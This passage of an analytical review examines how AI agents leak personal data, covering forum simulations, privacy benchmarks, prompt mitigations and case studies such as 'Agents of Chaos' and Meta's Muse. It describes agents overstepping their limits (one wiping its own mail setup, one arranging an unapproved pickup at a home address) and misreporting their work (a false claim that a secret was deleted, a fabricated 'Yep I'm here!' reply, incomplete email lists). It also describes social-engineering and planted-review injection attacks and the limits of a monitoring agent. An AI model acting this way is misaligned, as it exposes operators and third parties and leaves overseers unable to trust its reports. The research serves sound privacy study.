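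Another limitation is that the humans were invented. Each agent received a made-up character and a made-up person to serve, and it may have treated both as role-play. It also had no tasks to do for that person, so the profile's only apparent use was as material for posts. An OpenClaw agent that sorts someone's mail has other uses for that person's information, and its profile file probably contains less detail. These differences may well have raised disclosure in the simulation, although nobody has tested that.

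### Does one disclosure lead to another?

In the free-running forum, 12.8% of replies that followed a disclosing reply also disclosed something, compared with 1.6% of replies that followed a clean one. Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion and liken it to peer pressure. They give the increase as 8 times in their abstract, which matches these rates, and as 5.1 times in their introduction, which they don't explain.

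Differences between communities could produce the same pattern without any imitation. Suppose that every agent ignores the previous reply, and that 9% of replies appear in high-disclosure communities, where 16% of replies disclose something, while the other 91% appear in communities where 0.4% do. Out of 100,000 replies, the high-disclosure communities would produce 1,440 disclosures and the others 364, for an overall rate of 1.8%, the same as in the simulation. About 80% of disclosing replies would be in high-disclosure communities, where the next reply has a 16% chance of disclosing something. Across all communities, the chance that the next reply discloses something would be about 13% after a disclosing reply and about 1.6% after a clean one. These made-up shares almost exactly reproduce the published figures.

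The real mix of communities is surely less convenient, and imitation may well play some part, but we can't tell from the eightfold ratio how large that part is. Comparing replies within the same community would be more informative, and using the planted posts would be better still, because the researchers chose where to put them. However, the paper gives totals by model and by privacy instruction, not by level of planted oversharing. Priyanshu and colleagues cite research that found agents on the real Moltbook adapt little to one another, but they also cite experiments in which language models adopted shared conventions or a group's wrong answers.

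### Is 45.3% worse than 19.95%?

Priyanshu and colleagues also argue that single-message tests underestimate the danger. They compare a 45.3% leakage rate for OpenAI's models on their forum with a 19.95% baseline from *CIMemories*, an earlier benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025).

*CIMemories* gives a model about 147 invented facts about a person and asks it to write on that person's behalf to someone such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. The test covers ten people, with about 45 of these tasks each. GPT-5 labelled which facts each recipient should and shouldn't receive, and the test uses only the labels that simulated people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy all agreed on. In one example of a leak, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentions that the tenant's nursing licence has been suspended.

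The baseline is the average of two *CIMemories* scores, 25.08% for GPT-5 and 14.82% for GPT-4o. A third OpenAI model, o3, scored 38.51%, and including it would raise the average to 26.1%. Leaving it out is defensible because the forum experiment didn't use it. But that experiment used three smaller OpenAI models that have no *CIMemories* score, so the two averages cover different models.

More seriously, the scores have different units. *CIMemories* looks at the facts that the model should withhold in at least one task. Its score is the share of these facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across all tasks and five attempts at each. For GPT-5, the score was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after five attempts at each of the 40. So the "single-turn" baseline already combines leaks from about 200 separate messages.

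The 45.3% appears to be a share of posts. It must come from the frozen forum, because only about 2% of items in the free-running one disclosed anything, and four of the five levels in the frozen forum contained planted oversharing. Counting messages with leaks instead of facts leaked could change the figure considerably. As a rough conversion, if GPT-5 revealed 9.6% of 147 facts over 40 messages, it revealed about 14 facts, and if each appeared once in a different message, 35% of the messages would contain a leak. The true share would be lower if several facts appeared together, and higher if the model repeated itself. Measured the same way, the forum might be somewhat worse than the baseline or no worse, so these figures don't support the claim that leakage more than doubled.

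Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Loose Lips* by keeping the measure fixed and changing only the length of the conversation. They turned *CIMemories* into 4,410 dialogues between two agents. With small and medium-sized open-weight models, leakage was up to three times as high in six-turn dialogues as in single-turn ones. The absolute rates were low, with the models leaking on average about 0.8% to 4.7% of the facts they should have withheld in six-turn dialogues. Longer conversations seem to lead to more disclosure, but six turns also give an agent six chances to leak, so the increase doesn't show that an agent becomes more likely to leak at each turn as the conversation goes on.

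*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises *CIMemories* because many of its facts make sense only alongside others and because the published data lacks labels for a large part of the dataset, which makes results hard to reproduce. Some labels are missing because Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left a fact unlabelled for a given recipient when the simulated people disagreed, so a typical task has labels for only about 90 of the 147 facts. This restricts the test to clear cases, which makes the leaks it finds more convincing but leaves out the borderline questions that an agent often faces.

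Researchers have suggested that training for helpfulness may encourage models to share everything available. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the same benchmark, offers some support. It describes how a model can start volunteering irrelevant facts after further training to be helpful, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Results on newer models

All seven models in the forum experiment are older than those of late 2026. In October 2026 Guo and colleagues published tests of 12 agents built from eight newer models and four kinds of agent software. The agents did 936 office and personal tasks, each containing about three protected facts. Nobody asked for those facts, but the researchers worded the tasks to invite oversharing, for instance by asking for a message that would make sense on its own.

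Claude Opus 5 had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4%. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. The same model's rate could differ by more than 10 points depending on the software around it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra passed a sensitive background-check record to the hiring manager while preparing an update on a job candidate.

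Goel and Gurevych tested Claude Opus 4.7 on different tasks, so these numbers don't show that models have become worse since then. The rankings are similar, though, with a Claude Opus model leaking the least in both studies and a Gemini model leaking the most or close to it. Newer models still leak when a task invites it.

How often agents leaked information depended heavily on its type. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and Social Security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. They seem to protect information that looks secret. A stalker could still use a hotel booking, which doesn't look secret, to find out where someone will be on a particular night.

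*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to a plain request for personal details. Liu tested 17 open-weight models released between August 2025 and August 2026. Each agent held 12 personal details about its user, including an address and a passport number, and made bookings through a simulated website. Liu ran every booking once in a normal version and then in versions that each changed one thing. Agents sent the company an unnecessary detail in 2.4% of bookings in the normal version, and in 58% when the form had two extra fields marked as "recommended".

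Because nothing else changed, the extra fields must have caused the increase, even though the agents had standing instructions to share only what the service needed. Planted text also increased disclosure. When a customer review told AI assistants to include personal details in the booking notes, the details reached the company in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review. Larger models generally served their users better in this test, the reverse of what Gomaa and colleagues found, so a model's size is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted with an address.

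### Telling the agent to keep quiet

Priyanshu and colleagues tested whether instructing an agent in its system prompt not to reveal private information reduces disclosure. They included the instruction in half of the frozen-forum runs and counted the posts that disclosed private information with and without it.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
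| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

With 500 runs in each column, GPT-5 still averaged about one disclosing post per run under the instruction, and GPT-4o about four. In an extreme case, an agent given the instruction disclosed something in 27 of its 29 posts. The table gives totals, not rates, so a model could also have a lower total by writing fewer posts. Priyanshu and colleagues add that leakage stayed above 37.8% with the instruction, though on the project page this claim covers only "most models". GPT-5 and GPT-4o disclosed about equally often without the instruction, so its effect evidently depends on the model, and an operator can't assume that a sentence that works on one will work on another.

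Better instructions may reduce how much private information agents leak. Goel and Gurevych tried three instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first told the agent to read only what the task required. The second gave it four criteria for what to share, and the third made it list the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Among the errands the agents attempted, average leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also completed more errands correctly, and with the third instruction that share rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that removed private details from finished drafts cut leakage too, but it deleted so much necessary material that only 22.5% of the messages remained complete.

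These instructions may have worked better than the one in the forum because they told the agent how to decide what to disclose. "Don't disclose private information" leaves the agent to work out what counts as private, and a first name and a job may not seem private on a board full of introductions. The settings also differ, since an errand has a definite recipient and purpose, unlike a forum.

Instructions achieved less in other experiments. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 increasingly strict privacy prompts and found that it withheld necessary facts along with the private ones. Liu gave two models a checklist of what the test measured, and overall success rose by 9 points at most. Users in Liu's test had named two details the agent should ask about before sharing. Across the 17 models tested, agents sent such a detail without asking in 22% of bookings.

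Das and colleagues gave their agents the most explicit instructions of all, with a label on every fact stating whether they could reveal it. The agents leaked nothing to an honest insurer, but they revealed a patient's family history to a persistent one in up to 90% of cases. A clear rule may therefore be enough for ordinary conversations but fail against someone determined to get around it.

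## Case studies of agents that gave out private details

Experiments mostly measure leak rates using invented people in simulated apps. Case studies follow particular agents with working mailboxes and chat accounts, so they can show how a leak unfolds when a real person writes to a live agent. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, but it can't show how often, because people write up surprising incidents and ignore uneventful exchanges.

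A leak is more conclusive than a refusal. Shapira and colleagues explain in *Agents of Chaos* that a single counterexample is enough to prove a system vulnerable, but proving it robust takes extensive evidence. If the designer's agent gives a stranger her address, she learns that her address isn't safe with it, whereas a refusal only shows her that one wording failed once.

### Six agents on open channels

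*Agents of Chaos* tested six OpenClaw agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first gave the agents only the names of lab members and had them send those people greeting emails. They then invited colleagues and other interested researchers to break the agents in any way they could, and counted at least ten significant security breaches.

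These agents were easier to attack than a careful operator's would be. The researchers gave them unrestricted use of the command line and let outsiders message them on Discord, although OpenClaw's developers warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call their setup "homebrewed". The cases are therefore weak evidence about OpenClaw with its default settings, but better evidence about the designer's agent, which she also put in a channel that strangers can use.

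Newer models have replaced both models used in the trial. The cases still show the kinds of mistakes agents make, but today's agents may make them less readily.

### The Social Security number in the shoe refund

To test Jarvis, the researchers invented an operator called Daniel Varga and put the agent in charge of his mailbox. They filled it with correspondence. A refund request for some shoes included his Social Security number and bank account number, and another thread contained a personal secret about someone else. While the researchers were planting these details, Jarvis declined to send some of the sensitive ones, such as the Social Security number, so the researchers sent those by hand.

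One of the researchers then approached Jarvis as an outsider. He described a made-up project, mentioned Varga by name and said he had a deadline. Jarvis refused when he asked directly for the Social Security number, but it gave him a list of recent emails. When he asked for their contents, Jarvis included the number and the bank details in its reply.

The latest message in the refund thread briefly confirmed that the request was going through. Jarvis added all the details from Varga's earlier message, apparently to explain what the confirmation was about. This would have been helpful if Varga had asked for a summary of his own mail.

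Jarvis refused to send the Social Security number on its operator's behalf but later gave it to a stranger. An agent that considered who would receive the information should have treated the second request as much riskier. Jarvis may have reacted to the words "Social Security number" in a request and missed the number when it was one line in a longer text. A single case can't establish this, but the explanation fits the experiments in which agents protected Social Security numbers far better than hotel bookings.

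The setup is somewhat artificial, because few people email their Social Security number to a shoe shop. An address on an invoice is much more common and looks less secret, so an agent that passes on a Social Security number in the body of an email seems unlikely to withhold an address.

Jarvis's first list of what it held was also incomplete, with only six emails. When the outsider asked it to check for others, it found 18 conversations, including the one that contained the other person's secret. An operator who asks an agent what it has told a stranger could get a similarly incomplete answer, so checking the message logs is safer.

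### 124 email records for a man in a hurry

Ash's largest leak began when a researcher's email to it arrived without any text and he complained on Discord. He rejected the fixes Ash suggested and accused it of violating privacy, for which it apologised. Then he said that time was running out and asked for a list of all the emails since the previous day, supposedly to find his own faster.

Ash sent him 124 records with the sender and subject of each email, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the messages, it also sent the contents of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

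The researcher got the list without pretending to be Ash's operator. He had a plausible complaint, and by the time he asked for the list, Ash had already accepted blame and was trying to put things right. The pressure probably helped, but nobody ran the same conversation without it, so we can't tell how much. Other agents in the trial shared files with outsiders who gave no reason for asking.

The mailbox was Ash's own, so the people exposed were mainly those who had written to the agent. If the designer's agent did the same with her mailbox, the senders and subject lines alone could reveal her clinic, landlord and clients to the stranger.

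Ash could have asked its operator first, as the agents did when an email looked suspicious. Shapira and colleagues rate the agents at level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of autonomy, which means they can carry out parts of a task but can't reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. Telling an agent to ask about anything suspicious doesn't help much if a request for a full list of recent emails looks like technical support.

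### A refusal that contained an email address

Doug revealed the private email address of its operator, Andy, while refusing to arrange a meeting with him. This mistake was smaller than Ash's but harder to guard against, because Doug had become suspicious of the request and still gave out the address. Doug also sent a follow-up email to justify its refusal.

Doug was already suspicious, so making it more suspicious wouldn't necessarily have helped. It seems to have been cautious about the meeting but not about the other information in the conversation. Many polite refusals also risk giving away other details. "I can't share Maria's address" withholds the address but reveals her first name, and "she's travelling until Friday" reveals when her flat is empty.

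Doug and Mira also listed folders, transferred files and disclosed file contents, including potentially private emails, for people who had no authority over them. Some of these people were from outside the lab, and Andy had never mentioned them to the agents. In two of the controlled experiments, later Claude Opus models leaked less than any other model tested. Doug and Mira ran on an earlier Claude Opus model, so choosing a model family that leaks relatively little isn't enough to protect an operator.

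### Secrets about secrets

Another researcher emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash never revealed the password but did reveal that a secret existed. The researcher then pressed Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, so with her approval it wiped its own mail setup, which its operator later had to reinstall.

Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its operator could still see the email on the mail provider's website. The next day he asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook that mentioned the secret again.

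An agent can give away many personal facts just by admitting that it is keeping them secret, whereas a password is still useful to its owner when others know it exists. If an agent tells an abusive former partner that it has promised not to say where its operator moved, he learns that she has moved. Ash's mistaken report also shows why an operator who tells an agent to delete something it has posted should check the page herself.

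Flux, another of the agents, disclosed material without being asked. It read its own Discord messages, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began publicly posting its source code so that the two could compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes. The code wasn't personal data, but a similar mistake about who it was talking to could lead Flux to publish a profile of its operator.

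### What the agents resisted

The agents also withstood a number of attacks. Shapira and colleagues describe five failed attempts in addition to their eleven main cases:

- Agents identified a malicious instruction sent to them in a broadcast as a policy violation.
- An agent refused to help with email spoofing, which means forging the sender of a message.
- An agent that could use a service through its programming interface declined to alter the underlying data files directly.
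- An agent rejected an attempt at social engineering, the manipulation of someone into granting access or information.
- Agents coordinated with each other over suspicious requests to browse their configuration files.

Only the last of these directly concerns disclosure. OpenClaw's configuration files include the operator's profile, so keeping outsiders out of those files probably also protected some personal details.

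The 5 refusals among the 16 reported attacks don't show how often the agents resist attacks, because the researchers chose their main cases to illustrate different failures and reported only some of the attempts that didn't work. The refused requests involved forged email, configuration files, or a Social Security number requested by name, which all look like parts of an attack, whereas requests for a list of emails or a summary of a thread look like office work. Shapira and colleagues compare this with research on human misconduct, which finds that people follow legal and moral rules more reliably when the harm is obvious.

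### The keyboard sale on Facebook Marketplace

In September 2026, Muse, an agent for the general public that Meta had launched that month, gave out its operator's home address without any researcher trying to trick it. Muse reportedly had 3 million downloads in its first week, according to Arntz (2026) in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, an article published by the security company Malwarebytes.

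Grantham-Philips (2026) gives the fullest account in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, a report for the Associated Press. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. Muse accepted an offer at a price Robb later described as "lowball". When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave it to him and arranged a pickup that Robb didn't know about.

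Muse described the rest of the evening in a message to Robb, who posted a screenshot. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't home. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

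Muse then sent the buyer an apology, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day. Robb said he heard about all this only late that night. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

The exact times come only from Muse's own report, and the agents in the February trial sometimes misreported what they had done. There is little doubt that the visit happened, since Robb and the buyer later reconciled.

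### What Robb had allowed

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location in the Marketplace listing so that a buyer could eventually collect the keyboard, and he had approved automatic replies, according to Arntz, who drew on a report by Business Insider. Muse therefore didn't take the address from a private file.

Robb had also chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb later learned this permission let Muse share the address without asking him again. He had thought Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer. Although his setting permitted the disclosure, he hadn't knowingly agreed to let a particular stranger come to his building on a particular night.

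Sharing the address was arguably not much of a privacy violation, since a pickup address is meant to be given to a buyer, and a friend helping Robb with the sale might have shared it too. The risk came from not telling Robb that somebody was coming at nine. A friend would have told him, and would probably have asked first whether he'd be in.

In terms of contextual integrity, the transmission principle failed, although the information was of the right type and a buyer is normally a suitable recipient. Sellers usually give out an address only once they have accepted an offer and agreed on a time. Muse did both itself, so the agent that was supposed to respect this condition could also fulfil it. The condition normally depends on the seller's judgement, but Robb was not involved in either decision.

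The reply "Yep I'm here!" is harder to defend, however one interprets Robb's permission. He had approved automatic replies, but nothing in the reports suggests that he had approved false ones. The message kept the buyer waiting for another 11 minutes, nearly half of his time outside the building. It also told a stranger something about Robb's whereabouts. This buyer only wanted a keyboard, but someone with worse intentions could have used that information to harm Robb.

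### What Meta had advertised

In its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised several protections against this kind of surprise. Muse would check with people before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent, the Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine but apart from Muse, would have to approve anything Muse did before it reached the internet, and would ask the person for permission "when needed". People would decide how much access Muse had to each app, and could see a complete audit trail of what it had done and planned to do.

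A message that tells a stranger where someone lives is at least as sensitive as most emails, so a reader of this announcement could reasonably have expected Muse to ask first. But the words "when needed" also allow Muse not to ask, and the software may treat another question as unnecessary if the person has already chosen "always allow".

If Meta's description of the Sentinel is accurate, the Sentinel approved the message containing Robb's address. This would be expected if its job was to confirm that Muse had permission. A monitor of this kind can stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but it can't detect that the operator misunderstood them.

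The audit trail may have shown the planned pickup in time to cancel it, though this is unclear from the reports. Robb would have had to check it, and he was using Muse to avoid dealing with the sale. The announcement encouraged this hands-off use by describing an agent that keeps working after people close the app, negotiates on their behalf and can sell a car for more.

Meta also had some warning that Muse could mishandle personal data. According to TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026), Meta launched Muse over internal objections, and employees had reported that the agent got around guardrails and exposed users' photos. These reports concerned other failures, so they don't show that Meta knew about the problem with pickup addresses.

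### Meta's response

David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said that when Meta looked into similar reports, it "consistently learned" that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb disagreed, saying that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

At the time, Sood (2026) argued in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that neither the screenshots nor Singleton's statement proved whether Muse had overstepped a permission. The later explanation about "always allow" makes both men's accounts plausible, because Muse had asked for permission once, in general terms, during setup, but hadn't asked about this buyer.

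Singleton's defence is therefore weaker than it sounds. Meta found that the people who made these reports had all given permission, but if several of them were surprised by what they had permitted, that suggests the permission screen was unclear. His mention of similar reports also implies that, less than three weeks after launch, Robb's complaint wasn't the first of its kind. We can't estimate the rate of such complaints, because we don't know how many people made them or how many used Muse to sell things.

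Muse made at least one mistake that its permissions don't explain. It seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item he was selling. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press but didn't comment further. On its help pages, Meta warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions".

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he might use it again. His own building has security, and he worried more about what could have happened if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

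### Why an ordinary question was enough

The outsiders in the experiments and in *Agents of Chaos* often needed a pretext, pressure or many rounds of questions. Robb's buyer only had to ask where to collect the keyboard he had agreed to buy. He needed to know this and wasn't manipulating the agent, so a filter that looks for manipulation would have found nothing in his question.

A stricter rule about strangers wouldn't have worked well either, because Muse couldn't complete a sale with home pickup without giving the buyer the address. But if it gave the address to every buyer with a deal, anyone could get it by making an acceptable offer. A stalker who recognised Robb's listing could have asked the buyer's question in the same words.

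The right answer depended on whether Robb would be home, whether he was happy with the price, and whether he wanted this person to visit at all, none of which was in the conversation. A better model might have found some of that in his calendar, but the rest was up to him. In the Jarvis case, by contrast, the agent already had enough information to see that it should refuse.

Muse could have handled the bargaining alone and asked Robb only before it sent the address. Asking him about every message would have defeated the purpose of using an agent, but this one check would have taken him a few seconds and delayed the buyer until he replied. Arntz similarly warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its operator to a meeting.

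Arntz advises people who let an agent manage a listing to use a public meeting place. This works even if the agent judges badly, as long as it can't find the home address elsewhere, such as in a connected mailbox.

### People who never chose an agent

An agent can also put people other than its operator at risk. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, even if they never agreed to that. In the Jarvis test, the mailbox held another person's secret as well as Varga's bank details.

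It can also be unclear what an agent has read. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from the Messages app, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson replied that the feature was opt-in and required the user to turn on two separate settings. Aten said he had not turned them on. As in Robb's case, the user and the company disagreed about what the user had allowed, but this dispute was about what the agent could see, which also affected everyone who had messaged Aten. Grantham-Philips adds that in October 2026 Apple announced new controls on agents' access to mail, messages and browsing history on Macs, without naming any particular product.

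A system can expose a person even if nobody they know set it up. During 2026, chatbots gave out real people's phone numbers, in some cases in place of a business's number. A customer who wants a plumber then calls a stranger, who doesn't know why the calls keep coming and has no settings to change to stop them. The customer is as honest as Robb's buyer and isn't looking for a private person's details. An agent with access to a mailbox could make the same mistake if someone asked for the designer's studio number and it gave them a client's number from an email signature.

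## What agents on Moltbook revealed about their operators

Robb's address reached one buyer, whereas anyone who opens Moltbook can read what an agent posts there. Agents usually post without being asked anything, so their posts can show how often they volunteer personal details, but not how often they would give those details to someone who asked.

In the forum's first week, Luo and colleagues downloaded 86,497 posts through its public interface. They kept the posts of agents whose operators had linked an X account and had tweeted something besides the message used to claim an agent. That left 44,588 posts by 10,659 agents. The site listed about 1.6 million agents at the time, but the vast majority had never posted, and half of the agents in the sample had posted no more than twice.

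Claude Haiku read each post separately and judged whether it revealed something about the operator's health, finances, location, work, habits or relationships. It was instructed to ignore what agents wrote about themselves and to answer no when in doubt. Luo and colleagues then dropped any type of detail that already appeared in the agent's public bio, and counted only the posts that Haiku had flagged with high confidence. This left 6,220 posts (14.0% of all posts) from 3,685 agents (34.6% of all agents).

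The second figure is higher because an agent needs only one such post to be counted. It also rises with activity, and 47.9% of agents with at least five posts had disclosed something.

### How far to trust the judge

Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions by hand. Of 376 posts it had flagged with high confidence, 45 (12.0%) disclosed nothing new. Of 224 flagged with medium confidence, 92 (41.1%) were flagged wrongly, so the main results leave that group out. The researchers also read 361 posts that the judge had cleared and found 6 missed disclosures (1.7%).

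Because the judge cleared 34,987 posts, that last rate implies about 580 missed disclosures. Applying the same rates to the flagged posts gives about 5,470 real disclosures in the high-confidence group and 1,990 in the medium-confidence group. Including the missed disclosures, the total is roughly 8,000 posts, or 18%. The judge's mistakes therefore probably make the 14.0% figure too low, whereas in the simulated forum they could have inflated the count. This check is also stronger than any that Priyanshu and colleagues reported, because people read the posts.

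### Mostly jobs, sometimes a city

| Type of detail | Share of disclosing posts | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 75.5% | 27.3% |
| Location | 27.2% | 12.1% |
| Relationships | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Finances | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Daily habits | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| Health | 2.4% | 1.0% |

A post can contain several types, so the first column adds up to more than 100%.

The judge's definitions were broad. "Work" covered a profession or career status as well as an employer, and one published example is an agent that helps its human with Android development. "Location" included a country or time zone, and a street address would have counted in the same category as "based in Toronto". Names had no category. The 34.6% is therefore not a rate of doxxing, and the study gives no separate figure for home addresses.

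If work details were excluded, the share of agents that disclosed something would fall to between 12.1% and 27.7%. It would be 12.1% if every agent that revealed a non-work detail also revealed a location, and 27.7% if no agent revealed more than one type of non-work detail.

Some of the rarer posts revealed serious personal problems. One agent described its operator's severe blood disorder and long withdrawal from prescription sedatives. Another wrote that courts had seized its operator's bank accounts and that he could barely feed his family. Only 105 agents disclosed health information, but each did so on a public page that linked to the operator's X account.

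Luo and colleagues rank health and money as the most sensitive types of information and habits and relationships as the least, but someone trying to find a person would rank them differently. One agent described a report it delivers at 6:25 every morning, with the weather for its operator's children, the Norwegian news and the App Store ranking of his ski-tracking app. An app's store page usually lists its developer, so a post like this can identify someone without containing a name.

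Agents seem to have posted contact details much less often than descriptions of their operators. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, prepared 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days for release, using software that finds and masks personal data. It altered 0.47% of the text fields. The software looks for recognisable strings, and they had extended it to catch passwords, access keys and the word lists that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, all of which agents had posted. The figure isn't directly comparable with 14.0%, since most of the fields were comments, but the size of the gap suggests that agents were far more likely to write "my human is a developer" than to post a phone number.

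In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed Moltbook for 40 days and found email addresses and IP addresses in 1.3 million posts and their comments. They also found 12,470 Ethereum addresses and confirmed that 3,529 of them had a transaction history. Anyone who connects such an address to a person can see what that person has paid and received through it.

### Did the operators mean to share it?

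Luo and colleagues call these disclosures unintended, but their method can't show that. It removes only what the agent's Moltbook bio already mentioned. About half of the agents had no bio, so it removed nothing for them. The agent also writes its own bio during registration, so the bio is a poor record of what the operator wanted to keep private.

The filter also didn't check the operator's own X profile, so if a woman describes herself there as a developer in Toronto and her agent repeats it, the post counts as a disclosure. An operator may also have told the agent in a private configuration file to introduce itself and say what its human does. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see those files.

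Their first observation in support of the word is about tone. A second language model labelled each disclosing post positive, neutral, negative or mocking, and put 47.4% in the last two groups. They argue that people are unlikely to instruct an agent to mock them. But the model rated the tone of the post, which may have been about a failed trade or a software bug rather than the operator, and some operators enjoy a rude assistant. The model also rated only 1.2% of the posts neutral, which looks odd. With a different classifier, Brach and colleagues rated 66.6% of all the forum's posts neutral and 13.9% negative. Posts about operators may well be more emotional than the rest, but a difference this large is probably partly due to the classifier.

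The second observation is that three agents revealed private matters their operators had never mentioned on X, including mental health treatment, unemployment and a child's illness. These are the most disturbing cases in the study, but the three operators had only ever posted nine, two and two tweets, so almost anything about them would have been absent from X. One of the agents was also asking for money, and an operator who wanted donations would have had a reason to publicise his hardship.

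*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of the forum and found that language about identity peaked in the first two days, as agents introduced themselves, then fell sharply. Luo and colleagues sampled that first week, and most of the agents in their sample were on their first or second post. Agents are most likely to mention their operator's job and city when introducing themselves, as the simulated forum also suggested, and that is also when an operator is most likely to expect it.

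Some of the prompting came from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent with the forum's add-on fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it. One instruction was to "be the friend who shows up". An operator who installed the add-on agreed to let her agent take part, much as Robb agreed to automatic replies, but she may never have considered what it would talk about.

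"Unintended" is probably right for some of these posts and wrong for others, but the data don't give the proportions. The 34.6% figure counts agents that revealed something their bios didn't mention. Whether the operator intended the disclosure hardly matters for a job title, but it matters a great deal for a diagnosis. "Unintended" is also more plausible for a diagnosis, because few people would choose to announce one through a bot.

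### Invented facts and human authors

An agent may also have made the details up. The researchers who checked the judge could see whether a post claimed something about the operator, but not whether it was true. An agent that knows little about its human and has to write a post could easily invent a partner or a stressful job. An invented detail reveals nothing about the operator, but a false diagnosis next to someone's real X account could still harm them.

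People may have written some of the posts themselves. Luo and colleagues relied on documentation stating that people could only watch the forum, but researchers at the security company Wiz report in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone could post as an "agent" with a simple web request, and that the site had no way to tell the difference. Moltbook added a CAPTCHA in early February, but people could get past it by hand or with a language model, according to *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026). A post about an operator's divorce could therefore be the operator's own disclosure rather than the agent's.

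To address this problem, Luo and colleagues repeated their analysis without accounts that fell silent at night or posted at irregular intervals, as people do. One test removed 942 agents and a stricter one removed 2,142, about a fifth of the sample. The link between resemblance and disclosure barely changed. However, the tests checked only that link, not the 34.6% figure, and they relied on posting times, which reveal little about an agent that has posted twice.

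They also point out that posts arrived almost evenly around the clock, with 26.9% between midnight and 8 am US Eastern time, compared with 33.3% for a perfectly even spread. People in several time zones could also produce a nearly even spread without anyone posting overnight. Zhang and colleagues, who analyzed three times as many posts, found clear peaks during North American and European business hours. They take this as indirect evidence that people run most of the agents interactively. If so, operators would have prompted many of the posts and could have seen what the agent was about to discuss.

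### Agents that resemble their operators

Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether agents resemble their operators. They compared each agent's posts with up to ten of its operator's recent tweets on 43 features, such as how often they mention cryptocurrency, how negative they sound and how many capital letters they contain. On 37 of the features, operators who scored higher than other operators tended to have agents that scored higher than other agents.

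The resemblance was weak. The strongest correlation was 0.174, for capital letters, and the median was about 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Earlier research that Luo and colleagues cite found that even a single person's style carries over only weakly from one platform to another, with correlations of about 0.10 to 0.15.

To get one number for each pair, they converted every feature into a standard score, which is the distance above or below the group's average in standard deviations. The operator's 43 scores form a list *h* and the agent's form a list *a*. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

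similarity = (*h* · *a*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*a*‖)

The score is 1 if the agent differs from the average agent in the same proportions as the operator differs from the average operator. It is 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. The average pair scored 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.253, so many pairs probably scored below zero.

Agents with higher scores disclosed more often. After adjusting for factors such as the number and length of an agent's posts, Luo and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 1.32-percentage-point higher chance of at least one disclosure, or about 35.9% compared with the average of 34.6%. The margin of error puts that difference between roughly 0.5 and 2.2 points. An agent two standard deviations above the average score would be only about five points more likely to disclose something than an agent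 two standard deviations below it.

The effect grew to 3.40 points among operators with ten tweets. More tweets improve the measurement, so the true relationship may be stronger than the main estimate, though people who tweet more could also differ in other ways. Either way, how much an agent posts is a better guide to its operator's risk than how much it sounds like her.

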